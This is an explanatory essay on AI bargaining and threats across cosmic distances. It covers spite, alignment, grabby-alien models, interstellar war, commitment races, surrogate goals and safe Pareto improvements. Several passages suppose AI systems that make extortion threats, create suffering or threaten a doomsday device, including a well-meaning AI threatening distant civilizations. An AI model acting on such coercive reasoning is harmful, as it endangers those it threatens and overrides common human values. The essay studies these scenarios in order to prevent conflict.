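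A less spiteful AI might be easier to exploit, since others would expect it to avoid damaging fights. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this effect would probably be small, because other agents may not know what developers did to the AI. Distant agents would know even less.

None of these measures would stop an AI that makes threats only because it expects to gain. Designers could give it goals that concern only its own region, though it would then have no reason to trade with distant agents either. They could also forbid it to extort anyone, but the AI would have to judge what counts as a threat, which is difficult when nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. A rule against deliberately creating suffering avoids that problem because it forbids the act whatever its purpose. It would also cover a sadistic AI that made no demands. Surrogate goals, by contrast, mainly protect an AI's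 values when others threaten it.

Any such measure has to last, because nobody could correct the AI once it was dominant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that language models tend to revert to what they learned early in training. That is encouraging if developers discourage spite from the start, but they may struggle to remove spite that a model has already picked up from human writing. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that developers would have to predict how early tendencies turn into an AI's final goals, which nobody can do reliably.

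### Whether alignment would be enough

Work aimed at threats may be unnecessary if developers succeed at *alignment*, making an AI do what its operators intend. Most people don't want anyone tortured to influence a distant civilization, so an AI that served them wouldn't do it. Even a misaligned AI would probably be indifferent to suffering and have no particular reason to cause it, so general work on alignment may prevent more harm than work aimed at threats.

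But alignment may fail, and some failures would be much worse than others. The Center on Long-Term Risk would rather a misaligned AI be indifferent to humans than malicious. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that competitive training could select for dispositions largely independent of an AI's goals. Developers might therefore be able to remove a vengeful disposition from an AI even if they couldn't give it the goals they wanted.

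Success also depends on whom the AI serves. *David Althaus's Shortform* points out that sadists enjoy inflicting suffering, and that fanatics may believe it is right to inflict extreme suffering on people they regard as wrongdoers. An AI that faithfully served such a person could be worse than one that ignored its operators.

Even an AI with good intentions might make threats. One that wanted as little suffering as possible anywhere could threaten a distant civilization with a small amount of suffering to prevent a much larger amount there. If it was wrong about how the civilization would respond, it would create the suffering without preventing any. Roko attributed the same kind of reasoning to an AI that shared humanity's values, and called it "oh-so-very utilitarian". Yudkowsky replied that torture and threats of blackmail are contrary to common human values. An AI that had learned those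 values well would presumably agree, but one that had learned only to minimise total suffering might not.

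## Later contact with expanding alien civilizations

An AI that controls Earth may one day send probes to other galaxies and find some of them occupied by aliens. Each side could then affect the other causally, so the AI would have reason to care about its neighbour whatever its decision theory. Research on competing AIs already studies this kind of conflict, though here it might begin a billion years from now, with a rival from another planet.

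The rival would probably be an AI too. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, reasons that if technology on Earth develops in a typical way, other advanced civilizations will also have built superintelligent machines before first contact.

### How far an AI from Earth could reach

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so galaxies beyond a certain distance are already out of reach, even for light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the affectable universe, the region we could still influence, is a sphere around Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. Probes that kept up half the speed of light would get half as far, so they could reach only an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies.

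Two civilizations can meet even if neither could reach the other's home, because both may reach some place in between. If both start expanding today, they can meet only if their homes are less than 33 billion light years apart, twice the radius of the affectable region. A civilization that started earlier could come from further away. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have cut off the Milky Way and its 54 companion galaxies from everything else. Ord warns that all these limits assume the standard account of dark energy, which accelerates this expansion, and could be very different if that account is wrong.

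### The grabby aliens model

The best-known estimate of when an AI from Earth might meet an expanding alien civilization comes from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), which tries to explain why humans appeared so early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but some stars will shine for trillions of years, so if life can arise around those stars, most civilizations should appear much later than humans did. The paper supposes that *grabby* civilizations are filling the universe. These civilizations expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent new civilizations like humanity from arising there. Civilizations like humanity must therefore appear before the space is filled.

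The model has three parameters. One is the number n of *hard steps*, unlikely events such as the origin of life that must all happen before a civilization can appear. The chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to T<sup>n</sup>. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Earth's history gives a rough idea of n. If there were e hard steps during Earth's habitable period of about 5.4 billion years, each step should have taken 5.4/(e + 1) billion years on average, and the time left after the last step should average the same. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12.5 steps, and Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, which suggests 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate and consider anything from three to twelve plausible.

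Another parameter sets how often grabby civilizations arise. Its estimate comes from treating the present date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. This method works even if humanity never becomes grabby, as long as it had some chance of doing so.

The last parameter is the speed of expansion. Slowly expanding civilizations would be visible as huge patches in the sky long before they arrived. Fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so they have already occupied most places from which anyone could see them. Since astronomers see no such patches, Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

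Under these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. In the model, a cube 3.26 billion light years across contains about 70 million galaxies, so neighbouring civilizations would typically start between 0.4 and 2.5 billion light years apart. If humanity's descendants expanded too, they would meet aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The table shows how this time varies in two versions of the model.

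| | 1% chance of meeting within | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps, half light speed | 19 million years | 490 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Twelve steps, three-quarters light speed | 6 million years | 190 million years | 880 million years |

A simple calculation gives a time of the same order of magnitude. If two frontiers are 1 billion light years apart and each advances toward the other at half the speed of light, the gap shrinks by one light year every year. They meet after about a billion years, ignoring the expansion of space.

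If the model is right, an AI from Earth would end up with less than 1 per cent of the galaxies in the affectable region. If it cared about suffering or resources everywhere, its neighbours would control most of what it valued, and it could bargain with some of them.

### Whether anyone is there

Humanity may instead be alone. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord have argued that people who expect aliens often multiply best guesses that could be wrong by many powers of ten. Suppose the affectable region is equally likely to contain a thousand civilizations or only the one on Earth. The average is about 500, but there is still a 50 per cent chance that nobody else is there. The forum post *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes Ord as saying that humanity is more likely than not to be alone in the affectable region, though he considers the alternative quite plausible.

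Humans might also have arrived early for a simpler reason: small, long-lived stars may be bad places for life, because their flares could strip away a planet's atmosphere or because one side of the planet always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this would explain the early arrival only if advanced life nearly always needed a history like Earth's. Ocean worlds, for example, would avoid most of these problems.

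*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) objects that the model is in tension with the principle that no region of the universe is special, since it places humans in an empty patch of a mostly occupied universe. The model explains this placement, because new civilizations can only arise in empty patches. Astronomers could in principle test the model by looking for signs of large-scale engineering in very distant galaxies.

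But expanding civilizations might be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes machine industry that spreads without producing a strong signal. If expansion can be this quiet, an empty sky is weaker evidence that nobody is coming, and slower, possibly closer civilizations are harder to rule out. Ord points out that a patient civilization could also hide deliberately. It could settle each galaxy but delay visible activity until the light would no longer reveal it to anyone outside its eventual territory, so its neighbours would learn of it only when they met it.

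Soares expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light years away. He also argues that their head start in years is unlikely to exceed their distance in light years. Aliens that began expanding a billion years ago at nearly the speed of light would already be here if they had started much less than a billion light years away. This limits how close an old expanding civilization can be, but it doesn't show that any exist.

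The answer also depends on how one reasons from one's own existence. Under the *self-indication assumption*, a possible universe is more probable if it contains more observers in one's situation. Suppose a crowded universe and a sparse one seem equally likely at first, and the crowded one has a thousand times as many young civilizations. If every young civilization in the sparse universe sees an empty sky, but only one in ten does in the crowded universe, the assumption favours the crowded universe by 100 to 1. Without the assumption, one might compare only the proportions that see an empty sky, which favours the sparse universe by 10 to 1.

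*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes, however, that the self-indication assumption favors a universe with as many civilizations as possible, which seems to contradict astronomers' failure to find any. Anyone who accepts the assumption therefore has to explain what suppresses observers. The paper proposes a destructive "infection" that spreads through space. Grabby civilizations could also suppress observers by stopping others from arising in their territory.

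Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, revisits the calculation. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a summary by Buhler, which says that Hanson's group and Cook both expect humanity's descendants to meet aliens if they expand, and expect aliens to settle this part of the universe if they don't. MacAskill has said that one could reasonably put the chance of such alien settlement at 90 per cent. A later post in the same series estimates that other civilizations would take at least 84 per cent of the resources that Earth's successors would otherwise have used.

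That figure assumes some form of EDT. Someone who treats her choice as also settling what her exact copies do has a reason to give more weight to universes with many copies of her, and those universes tend to be crowded. Her decision theory can therefore affect how likely she should assume contact to be when she makes plans, even though the contact itself is causal.

### Attack and defence

Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about what happens when two civilizations meet. They might fight, or they might settle on a peaceful border.

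Naudé presents the *dark forest* hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu. According to this hypothesis, no civilization can be sure of another's intentions, and a weak one might suddenly become dangerous after a technological breakthrough, so it is safest to destroy any stranger on discovery. In the game he uses to illustrate this, an alien civilization picks up a broadcast from Earth and can reply, stay silent or strike. Replying and staying silent are both worth nothing to it, while striking has a positive value because it removes a possible future enemy. The aliens therefore strike, and Earth would have done better not to broadcast.

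This conclusion depends on assuming that a strike takes no resources and always succeeds. Suppose that removing the enemy is worth 10, the strike uses resources worth 1, and retaliation by any survivors would cause a loss of 1,000. Striking is then worthwhile only if the chance of leaving survivors able to retaliate is below 0.9 per cent. An attacker might achieve that against a civilization on one planet. It would be much less likely to destroy an AI spread across thousands of galaxies, because news of the first strike would reach many of them before the last weapon did.

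No one knows whether attackers or defenders have the advantage at these distances, but the answer may depend on what the attacker wants. To take a galaxy intact, the attacker has to send equipment across millions of light years and slow it down on arrival. Ord says that slowing down is a major challenge for fast spacecraft and that collisions with dust become more dangerous as speed increases. The defender can draw on a whole galaxy's energy and matter, and could scatter dust in the attacker's path or destroy whatever it was about to lose. Conquest therefore looks hard between civilizations with similar technology.

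An attacker that only wants to destroy doesn't need to slow down. A projectile fired from a million light years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light arrives about 10,000 years after the light from its launch. At 99.99 per cent, the warning shrinks to about 100 years. If destruction is much easier than conquest, neither side gains much from a war, but both can make serious threats.

Naudé mentions another possible weapon, a message containing harmful code or instructions for building a disguised bomb. It would travel at the speed of light and take very little energy to send. An AI could examine messages in isolation before acting on them, but fear of such an attack might make it reluctant to read a stranger's proposals at all.

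### Negotiating across a billion light years

The expansion of space limits how many messages two distant parties can ever exchange. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates this limit for a civilization's home galaxy and its colonies. A signal sent today can cross at most 16.6 billion light years, measured by how far apart galaxies are now, and every message in a conversation uses up part of that total. If a colony is R billion light years from home and the settlers travelled at a fraction v of the speed of light, the number of messages that can pass back and forth after they arrive is

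n = 16.6/R − 1/v

The same reasoning, without the final term for the journey, applies to two civilizations that already exist. If their home galaxies are 1 billion light years apart, they can send 16 messages in total, and each civilization waits more than 2 billion years for a reply. If the galaxies are more than 8.3 billion light years apart, neither civilization can ever get a reply.

Outposts on either side of a border can talk much more easily. Those in galaxies 6 million light years apart have time for well over 2,000 messages. But they would have to negotiate largely without consulting home. In the example of two frontiers that meet after a billion years, each side's outposts would be about 500 million light years from home, so asking for instructions and getting a reply would take more than a billion years.

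In an emptier universe, contact would happen further out, where this problem is worse. An AI that expands at half the speed of light without meeting anyone will never receive a signal from about 70 per cent of the volume it eventually settles. Its outposts there would have to handle any alien contact on their own. Their goals might also have drifted, so a neighbour could not be sure that an agreement with one outpost bound the rest.

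Long delays also make it hard to verify an agreement. Even if one AI shared its source code, the other couldn't easily check that the same code controlled ships and factories a hundred million light years behind the border, because telescopes would show those places as they were a hundred million years earlier.

The two AIs might do better to build a new AI together at the border, with each inspecting every part, and give it a mixture of their goals. This kind of merger is called a *values handshake*. Each side could then hand over territory in stages and stop if the other fell behind. But the merged AI would need to control enough resources to punish cheating, and neither side could be certain that the other had not kept a reserve far from the border. Mature civilizations would probably be much better at such checks than humans are, but they couldn't inspect a distant galaxy faster than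 light.

### Why capable civilizations might still fight

Two very capable AIs would know that war wastes resources, but they might still disagree about who would win. Suppose they are contesting territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If both think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects to gain 60 from war. No division of the territory can give both 60, so they fight, although at least one must be too optimistic.

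Mature civilizations may be less likely to make this mistake. Once two civilizations have reached the limits of technology, their strength depends mainly on how much matter and energy they control. Ord shows that an observer who saw an expanding civilization in the sky could work out where it began, how fast it was moving and how far it had actually spread. Such estimates would help both sides predict the outcome of a war. But a civilization that had hidden its expansion would be harder to assess, and it might struggle to prove that it was stronger than it looked without also revealing weaknesses.

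A change in the balance of power could also cause a war. Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of winning now, but only a 20 per cent chance once its neighbour has finished developing its own galaxies. Fighting today is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to the AI. If it waits, the neighbour will need to offer it only 20 − 10 = 10 to keep the peace. The AI therefore has a reason to attack now unless the neighbour can commit to keep offering at least 40. The problem should fade once both sides have stopped growing, so the first few million years after contact may be the most dangerous.

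A border also does not settle every dispute. Two AIs that each want resources for themselves can divide the galaxies and leave each other alone, but an AI that wants to minimize suffering will care what its neighbour does on the other side. If the neighbour causes suffering as a by-product of something useful, the AI might compensate it for using another method. The neighbour might also threaten to create more suffering unless it receives more territory.

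A threat from a neighbouring civilization after contact avoids several problems that distant, unreachable agents face. The neighbour can state its demand, show that it is serious and see whether the AI has complied. If the AI refuses, the neighbour may have a further reason to carry out the threat, because in a crowded universe most civilizations would have more than one neighbour, and the others could be watching. Their presence also gives the AI a reason to refuse, since a record of giving in would invite more demands.

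### Commitments made long before contact

An AI's probes can't wait for instructions if they meet an alien civilization, so the AI may have to fix much of its bargaining policy before it knows that anyone is there. If a neighbouring AI has done the same, their probes could fight over incompatible demands, as in a commitment race, even though neither AI was trying to commit first.

The AI could send a correction after the probes, but it might arrive late. If the AI changes its mind a million years after launch, a message at the speed of light takes another million years to catch a probe travelling at half that speed, and 99 million years to catch one travelling at 99 per cent of it. The expansion of space, which these figures don't include, would lengthen both times and could prevent the message from ever arriving.

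Expanding quickly helps an AI claim territory before its neighbours do, so the AI may be tempted to launch early. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that if a young civilization can already see another one expanding, the visible civilization will almost always limit how far the young one can spread. He also finds that a higher maximum travel speed helps the young civilization only up to a point.

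The obvious reply to worries about early commitments is that the AI has plenty of time. If contact is hundreds of millions of years away, it can study bargaining for a million years before it launches anything. Without neighbours, that delay would put only about one part in 5,000 of the affectable region out of reach. With a neighbour whose frontier is a billion light years away and advancing at half the speed of light, the delay would move the eventual border about 250,000 light years closer to Earth. If the AI had such neighbours on every side, the delay would reduce the volume it could settle by about 0.15 per cent.

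The AI can also prepare without binding itself to a particular demand. Its probes could carry a copy of the AI that can bargain, or orders to hold their position and avoid threats until they have learned more about the other side. If the AI saw another civilization coming, it could also use the time before contact to prepare. If a civilization starts a billion light years away and expands at half the speed of light, light from the start of its expansion reaches Earth a billion years before the civilization does. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning is still about 10 million years.

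This reply is convincing for problems the AI can solve by thinking, such as how to design a border treaty or inspect a machine, but less so for problems that depend on what the other side has already done, such as sending out probes with a crude demand and no way to recall them.

The AI must also want to use the time well. If it kept a crude bargaining policy or a desire for revenge from its early days on Earth, it might spend a million years preparing to act on it more effectively.

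## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

An AI that refuses every threat will still sometimes face a threatener that carries out its threat. If the AI cares about suffering, the threatener could cause suffering across a galaxy. *Surrogate goals* are meant to make executed threats harmless.

### Giving threateners a harmless target

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann explains the idea with an example of two people, Alice and Bob. Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across exists. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out that threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

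After the change, Alice regards the sphere as a disaster and may still pay Bob not to make it, so a surrogate goal protects what she originally cared about but doesn't prevent extortion. She can combine it with other defences, such as a policy of refusing to pay. Humans can't easily acquire such a goal, but designers might be able to give one to an AI. If an AI on Earth wanted to prevent platinum spheres as well as suffering, the distant AI that wants statues could threaten to make spheres instead of suffering minds.

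According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in 2017. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea as a safeguard against an AI that ends up maximising the opposite of what it should value. He concluded that it fails because an agent whose surrogate goal makes it really dread spheres, for example, has a reason to protect itself from threats about spheres by adding another surrogate goal or deleting the first.

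Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its new goals. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could adopt a policy of taking threats about spheres as seriously as threats to its life.

### A worked example

Suppose a target concedes to a threat 40 per cent of the time, in which case the threatener gains 10 and the target loses 10. Otherwise the threatener carries out the original threat, and it loses 1 while the target loses 100. The threatener then expects to gain 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1, or 3.4. The target expects to lose 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 100, or 64.

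The target now adopts a surrogate goal, and it concedes to threats against that goal as often as it did to the original threats. The threatener loses 0.9 if it carries out the surrogate threat, which does no harm to the target's original goals. The threatener expects to gain 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 3.46. This is slightly more than before, so it switches to the surrogate threat. The target's expected loss, measured by its original goals, falls from 64 to 4.

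The discount of 0.1 gives the threatener a reason to switch, but it also makes it worthwhile to threaten targets who are slightly less likely to concede. The minimum chance of concession that justifies a threat falls from 1/11, or 9.1 per cent, to 0.9/10.9, or 8.3 per cent. A target whose chance of conceding lies between these two figures would face a threat that nobody would have made before. The target in the example still benefits unless the surrogate goal attracts more than sixteen times as many threats.

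The target could adopt a rule for responding to threats instead of a new goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines a *surrogate threat* as a threat to bring about something that would be bad for the threatener but wouldn't affect the target's original goals. A target's policy is *concession-equivalent* if, for any demand, it is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible original threat that would be r times as bad for the threatener to carry out. The ratio r is slightly above 1 (1/0.9, or about 1.11, in the example). If threateners believed the target would follow the rule, it could meet this definition just as a change of values could, though convincing them is harder when the parties never meet.

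### Choosing a surrogate goal

A surrogate goal that came up in ordinary situations would distract the AI from its other goals, so Baumann suggests basing it on something that almost never occurs naturally. He also suggests a dormant goal, which would make the AI care about spheres only when somebody makes them to carry out a threat. The AI would then have to tell threats from offers, which is difficult when the baseline is unclear.

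The surrogate goal also has to be separate from the original ones. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could violate both goals by killing her. Even if the goals are separate, he might threaten both to put more pressure on her. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate goal with no upper limit. If Alice considers bigger spheres worse, for example, Bob can raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger one.

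Ideally, adopting a surrogate goal would leave threats exactly as attractive as before. Baumann calls a change like this *threatener-neutral*. Threateners will make more threats if the change makes threats much more attractive, but they may punish the AI for the change if it makes threats less attractive. They would target the AI's original goals, because those are what it cares about when it decides whether to adopt a surrogate.

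Neutrality is hard to achieve because the cost of platinum may vary between threateners. If making the sphere costs a threatener 1.2, it expects only 3.28 from the surrogate threat, so it goes back to the original threat and the target's expected loss returns to 64. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models the case in which only the threatener knows what carrying out each threat would cost it. A target that has to guess these costs could offer a bigger discount, but if the surrogate threat costs a typical threatener only 0.5, threats become worthwhile against any target with more than a 4.8 per cent chance of conceding.

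Baumann also considers several agents with similar goals. Suppose Alice's relatives want her to live, and each of them adopts a different surrogate goal. Bob can put pressure on the whole family by threatening Alice's life, but a threat against one relative's surrogate goal affects only that relative. A distant AI might likewise prefer to threaten suffering, because that would put pressure on every AI that cares about suffering. If 1,000 such AIs each had a different surrogate goal, the threatener would need 1,000 different threats to have the same effect. The AIs would be safer with a single shared surrogate goal, but they would have to settle on it without communicating, and there is no obvious reason for them all to choose platinum spheres.

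In a more ambitious version, the AI's surrogate goal is to prevent something its original goals favour, such as a new society of happy people. Carrying out a threat would then make the world better by the AI's original standards. Baumann thinks this version is especially likely to fail.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one example of a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Let p be the programs that the agents would have followed, and U<sub>i</sub>(p) the resulting payoff to agent i. A transformation f is an SPI on a set of programs P if

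U<sub>i</sub>(f(p)) ≥ U<sub>i</sub>(p) for every agent i and every p in P

"Safe" means that this holds for every p, so nobody has to predict how the others will bargain or agree with them about what is fair. Surrogate goals are only approximately SPIs, because the discount may attract extra threats. Two countries that let a simulated war settle a dispute are using an SPI if they make the same demands as before. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests single combat as a historical precedent.

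*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gave the first formal account. In its main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, which gives the invader 5 and the victim −5, so both commissions raise armies. The table gives the payoffs when both countries are armed, with Aliceland's first.

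| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country has an army, the payoffs are the same except that clashing demands give each side 1, because no war follows. The parliaments can therefore tell their commissions not to raise armies, but to treat a clash as if it were still worth −3 to each side. The commissions then face the same choice as in the table, so they should make the same demands as they would with armies, and nobody dies if those demands clash.

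The parliaments don't need to know how likely a clash is. If the commissions play the game's symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the old instructions would have led to war one time in sixteen. In that case, the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

The argument makes two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play any two games with the same structure in the same way. The second is easier to doubt, since a commission might be more cautious when −3 stands for a real war. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels and context can influence choices, but suggest including any relevant context in the description of the game.

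They prove that a new game is an SPI on the original exactly when one can match the outcomes of the two games so that everyone does at least as well in the new one. They also show that players can reach any SPI in a program equilibrium, provided that by default each would have received at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff that the other players can force on it. In the desert example, each parliament tells its commission to play the new game if the other parliament has given a matching instruction, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. If Aliceland's instruction didn't depend on Bobbesia's, Bobbesia could invade an unarmed Aliceland.

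Sometimes only one player has to change its instructions. In another example, two robots choose which project to work on and share a resource. The first robot would steal from the resource, so the second tightly controls access. The first robot's owner forbids it to steal, but tells it to value each combination of projects as if it were still stealing and access were still tightly controlled. The second robot then relaxes its controls, and both robots choose projects as they would have before. A combination that was worth 2 to the first owner and 4 to the second is now worth 3 and 5. This kind of SPI could suit an AI whose counterpart can't make commitments, although the counterpart would have to know about the change.

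Insisting on safety also rules out some worthwhile agreements. Suppose two representatives are equally likely to reach an outcome worth 4 to the first player and nothing to the second, or the reverse. Each player gets 2 on average, so an agreement that gives each of them 3 is better on average for both. It isn't an SPI, though, because the player who would have received 4 gets less.

### Tokens, payments and outside buyers

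Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI is NP-complete under their assumptions, so nobody knows a method that is fast for all large games. The problem becomes easier if the players can settle their dispute with *tokens*, symbols that have no effect until the players commit to act on them. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends this method by letting players pay each other, destroy some of their own gains, or deal with an outsider.

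The method works because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the player's incentives. In one version of Chicken, the first driver gets 6 for daring alone, 3 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and −9 in a crash. The players can change these figures to 6, 3.6, 2 and −6 by committing to payments and to different actions for each pair of tokens. This moves each payoff a fifth of the way towards 6 and leaves the second driver's payoffs the same. The first driver has the same incentives as before and is never worse off.

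Destroying gains can make an SPI possible. Sometimes the only way to improve an outcome for one player also improves it for the other, which would change the other's incentives. If the other player commits to destroying its extra gains, its incentives stay the same. In two-player games where tokens alone can't produce an SPI, destroying gains can help only one of the players.

The players could instead sell the excess. In a symmetric version of Chicken, a crash is worth −18 to the two drivers together, and every other outcome is worth 6. The drivers commit to replacing a crash with a safe outcome and giving the 24 units they save to whoever holds a certificate. They can't keep those units, because a painless crash would encourage them to dare. They sell the certificate beforehand and share the price, which they get however they play. A buyer who expects each driver to dare one time in six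 would pay up to 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested tokens with burning and with payments on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Both methods produced SPIs more often than earlier ones and with larger gains, and payments helped most. Games with random payoffs don't much resemble extortion, so these results are weak evidence of how often AIs could use SPIs against threats. Agents in unreachable regions also can't transfer money or sell certificates to an outsider, so a payment between them would itself have to be an acausal trade.

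### Agreeing to renegotiate

Everyone is at least as well off if everyone adopts an SPI, but an individual agent might still prefer to opt out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when agents would choose to take part. Unlike the two parliaments, these agents assign probabilities to what the others will do. Each submits a program that can read the others' code.

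A *renegotiation program* contains a default program, which it follows against any program that doesn't renegotiate. Against another renegotiation program, it computes the outcome if both followed their defaults. If that outcome is wasteful, it picks one that is better for both sides and switches to it if the other program has picked the same one. Otherwise it follows its default.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two agents deciding what values to give a successor AI. One demands a 50 per cent share of those values. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. With ordinary programs, the result would be disaster. With renegotiation programs, the agents could make the same demands but agree that, if the demands clash, each will try to take over without using the device. They would still fight, but both would prefer this to the disaster.

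DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each agent will always choose some renegotiation program if it is certain that others won't punish it for doing so, meaning that any program that doesn't renegotiate with it will treat it exactly as it would have treated the agent's default program. They also assume that an agent chooses to renegotiate when it expects to do equally well either way.

Another result sets a lower limit on the agents' payoffs. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Each agent has a lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, usually what it gets by conceding everything. Together, these payoffs are called the *Pareto meet minimum*. In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, the third is worth 1 to each, and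 no meeting is worth nothing. The minimum is therefore 1 for each principal. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite slot, they can fall back on the third.

Offering this fallback is safe because it doesn't reward aggression: the other side gets no more than it would have received by conceding. Under similar assumptions about beliefs, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that every agent is willing to renegotiate at least this far, and that no higher minimum can be guaranteed in general because some beliefs prevent further improvement. In the earlier extortion example, if conceding is the worst efficient outcome for the target, the result would limit its loss to 10 instead of 100. But if the threatener could demand everything the target has, the guarantee would protect the target very little.

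These results assume that the agents commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to programs that nobody submitted. The Center on Long-Term Risk says its unpublished work suggests the core argument doesn't need independent commitments, though it hasn't checked this precisely.

The assumptions about beliefs are more doubtful. An agent that fears others will exploit it if it studies them too closely might base its demands on a simple fact, such as whether they use SPIs at all. It could then bargain harder against everyone who does. The published version of one algorithm also offers the fallback to counterparts that renegotiate more aggressively, which gives them little reason to be less aggressive. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks a conditional offer would probably solve this second problem.

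### Bolder demands

If conflict becomes less harmful, agents may take more risks. In the earlier example, each of the two AIs should lock in a demand for 60 out of 100 only if the chance that the other has done so is below one-fifth. If an SPI gives each of them 30 after a clash instead of nothing, this threshold rises to one-half. If both AIs put the chance at 30 per cent, they both wait and get 50 without the SPI, but with it they both lock in their demands and get 30. The SPI improves the result of a clash but leaves both AIs worse off, because without it they wouldn't have clashed.

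Agents may therefore refuse to take part in an SPI unless they know that it won't lead the other side to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two possible requirements:

- *Participation independence*: an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its counterpart hadn't taken part in the SPI.
- *Foreknowledge independence*: an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart wouldn't take part.

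Suppose one of the AIs locks in a demand for 60 because it expects the other to use an SPI. This satisfies participation independence, since the other AI can't reduce the demand by opting out. But it violates foreknowledge independence, because the first AI would have waited if it had known the other wouldn't use an SPI. If the other AI has also locked in its demand and doesn't use SPIs, both get nothing.

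Participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are enough for the result on renegotiation. The argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear, but this requirement would prevent an SPI from making conflict more likely with agents that don't use SPIs.

The Center on Long-Term Risk compares foreknowledge independence with Vojtěch Kovařík's objection that the usual framing of SPIs is unrealistic. For an SPI to work fully as intended, everybody must behave before the dispute as if nobody had thought of SPIs. But developers who know that executed threats will be harmless have a reason to build AIs that concede less often. They might do this unintentionally, for instance by keeping whichever AIs get the best results.

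In the extortion example, the developers lose 4 on average if their AI gives in to 40 per cent of surrogate threats, and nothing if it always refuses them. But a threatener that noticed this policy of refusal would expect to lose 0.9 by making a surrogate threat. If the AI still gave in to 40 per cent of original threats, the threatener would make one of those instead and expect to gain 3.4. The developers' expected loss would then return to 64.

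Oesterheld agrees that it would be a problem if he planned to give an AI a surrogate goal in twenty years and the plan changed how he trained his AIs in the meantime. The problem is smaller if an agent adopts the goal first and then makes all its later decisions itself. Such an agent would see a carried-out threat against its surrogate goal as a disaster, so it would have no reason to become bolder. People could do something similar by hiring lawyers to settle a dispute and paying them as if a harmless clash were a real one, although they might then look for more aggressive lawyers. A dominant AI has no competitors on Earth to push it towards bolder demands, but its developers may have had many when they designed it.

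### Choosing among improvements

Two sides can agree to avoid a war and still disagree about what should replace it. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a version of the desert dispute with an additional SPI, under which Aliceland annexes the desert after a peaceful clash. Aliceland prefers this SPI, and Bobbesia prefers the original. If each insists on its favourite, they may end up with neither SPI.

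Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a player can accept any SPI the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. Even the less favourable SPI would save Bobbesia from a war. If both sides are this accommodating, they need another rule for choosing an SPI, but that seems a smaller problem. In a symmetric game, the symmetric SPI is an obvious choice. DiGiovanni and colleagues' fallback also helps, because agents can offer a set of outcomes that are no better for the other side than full concession.

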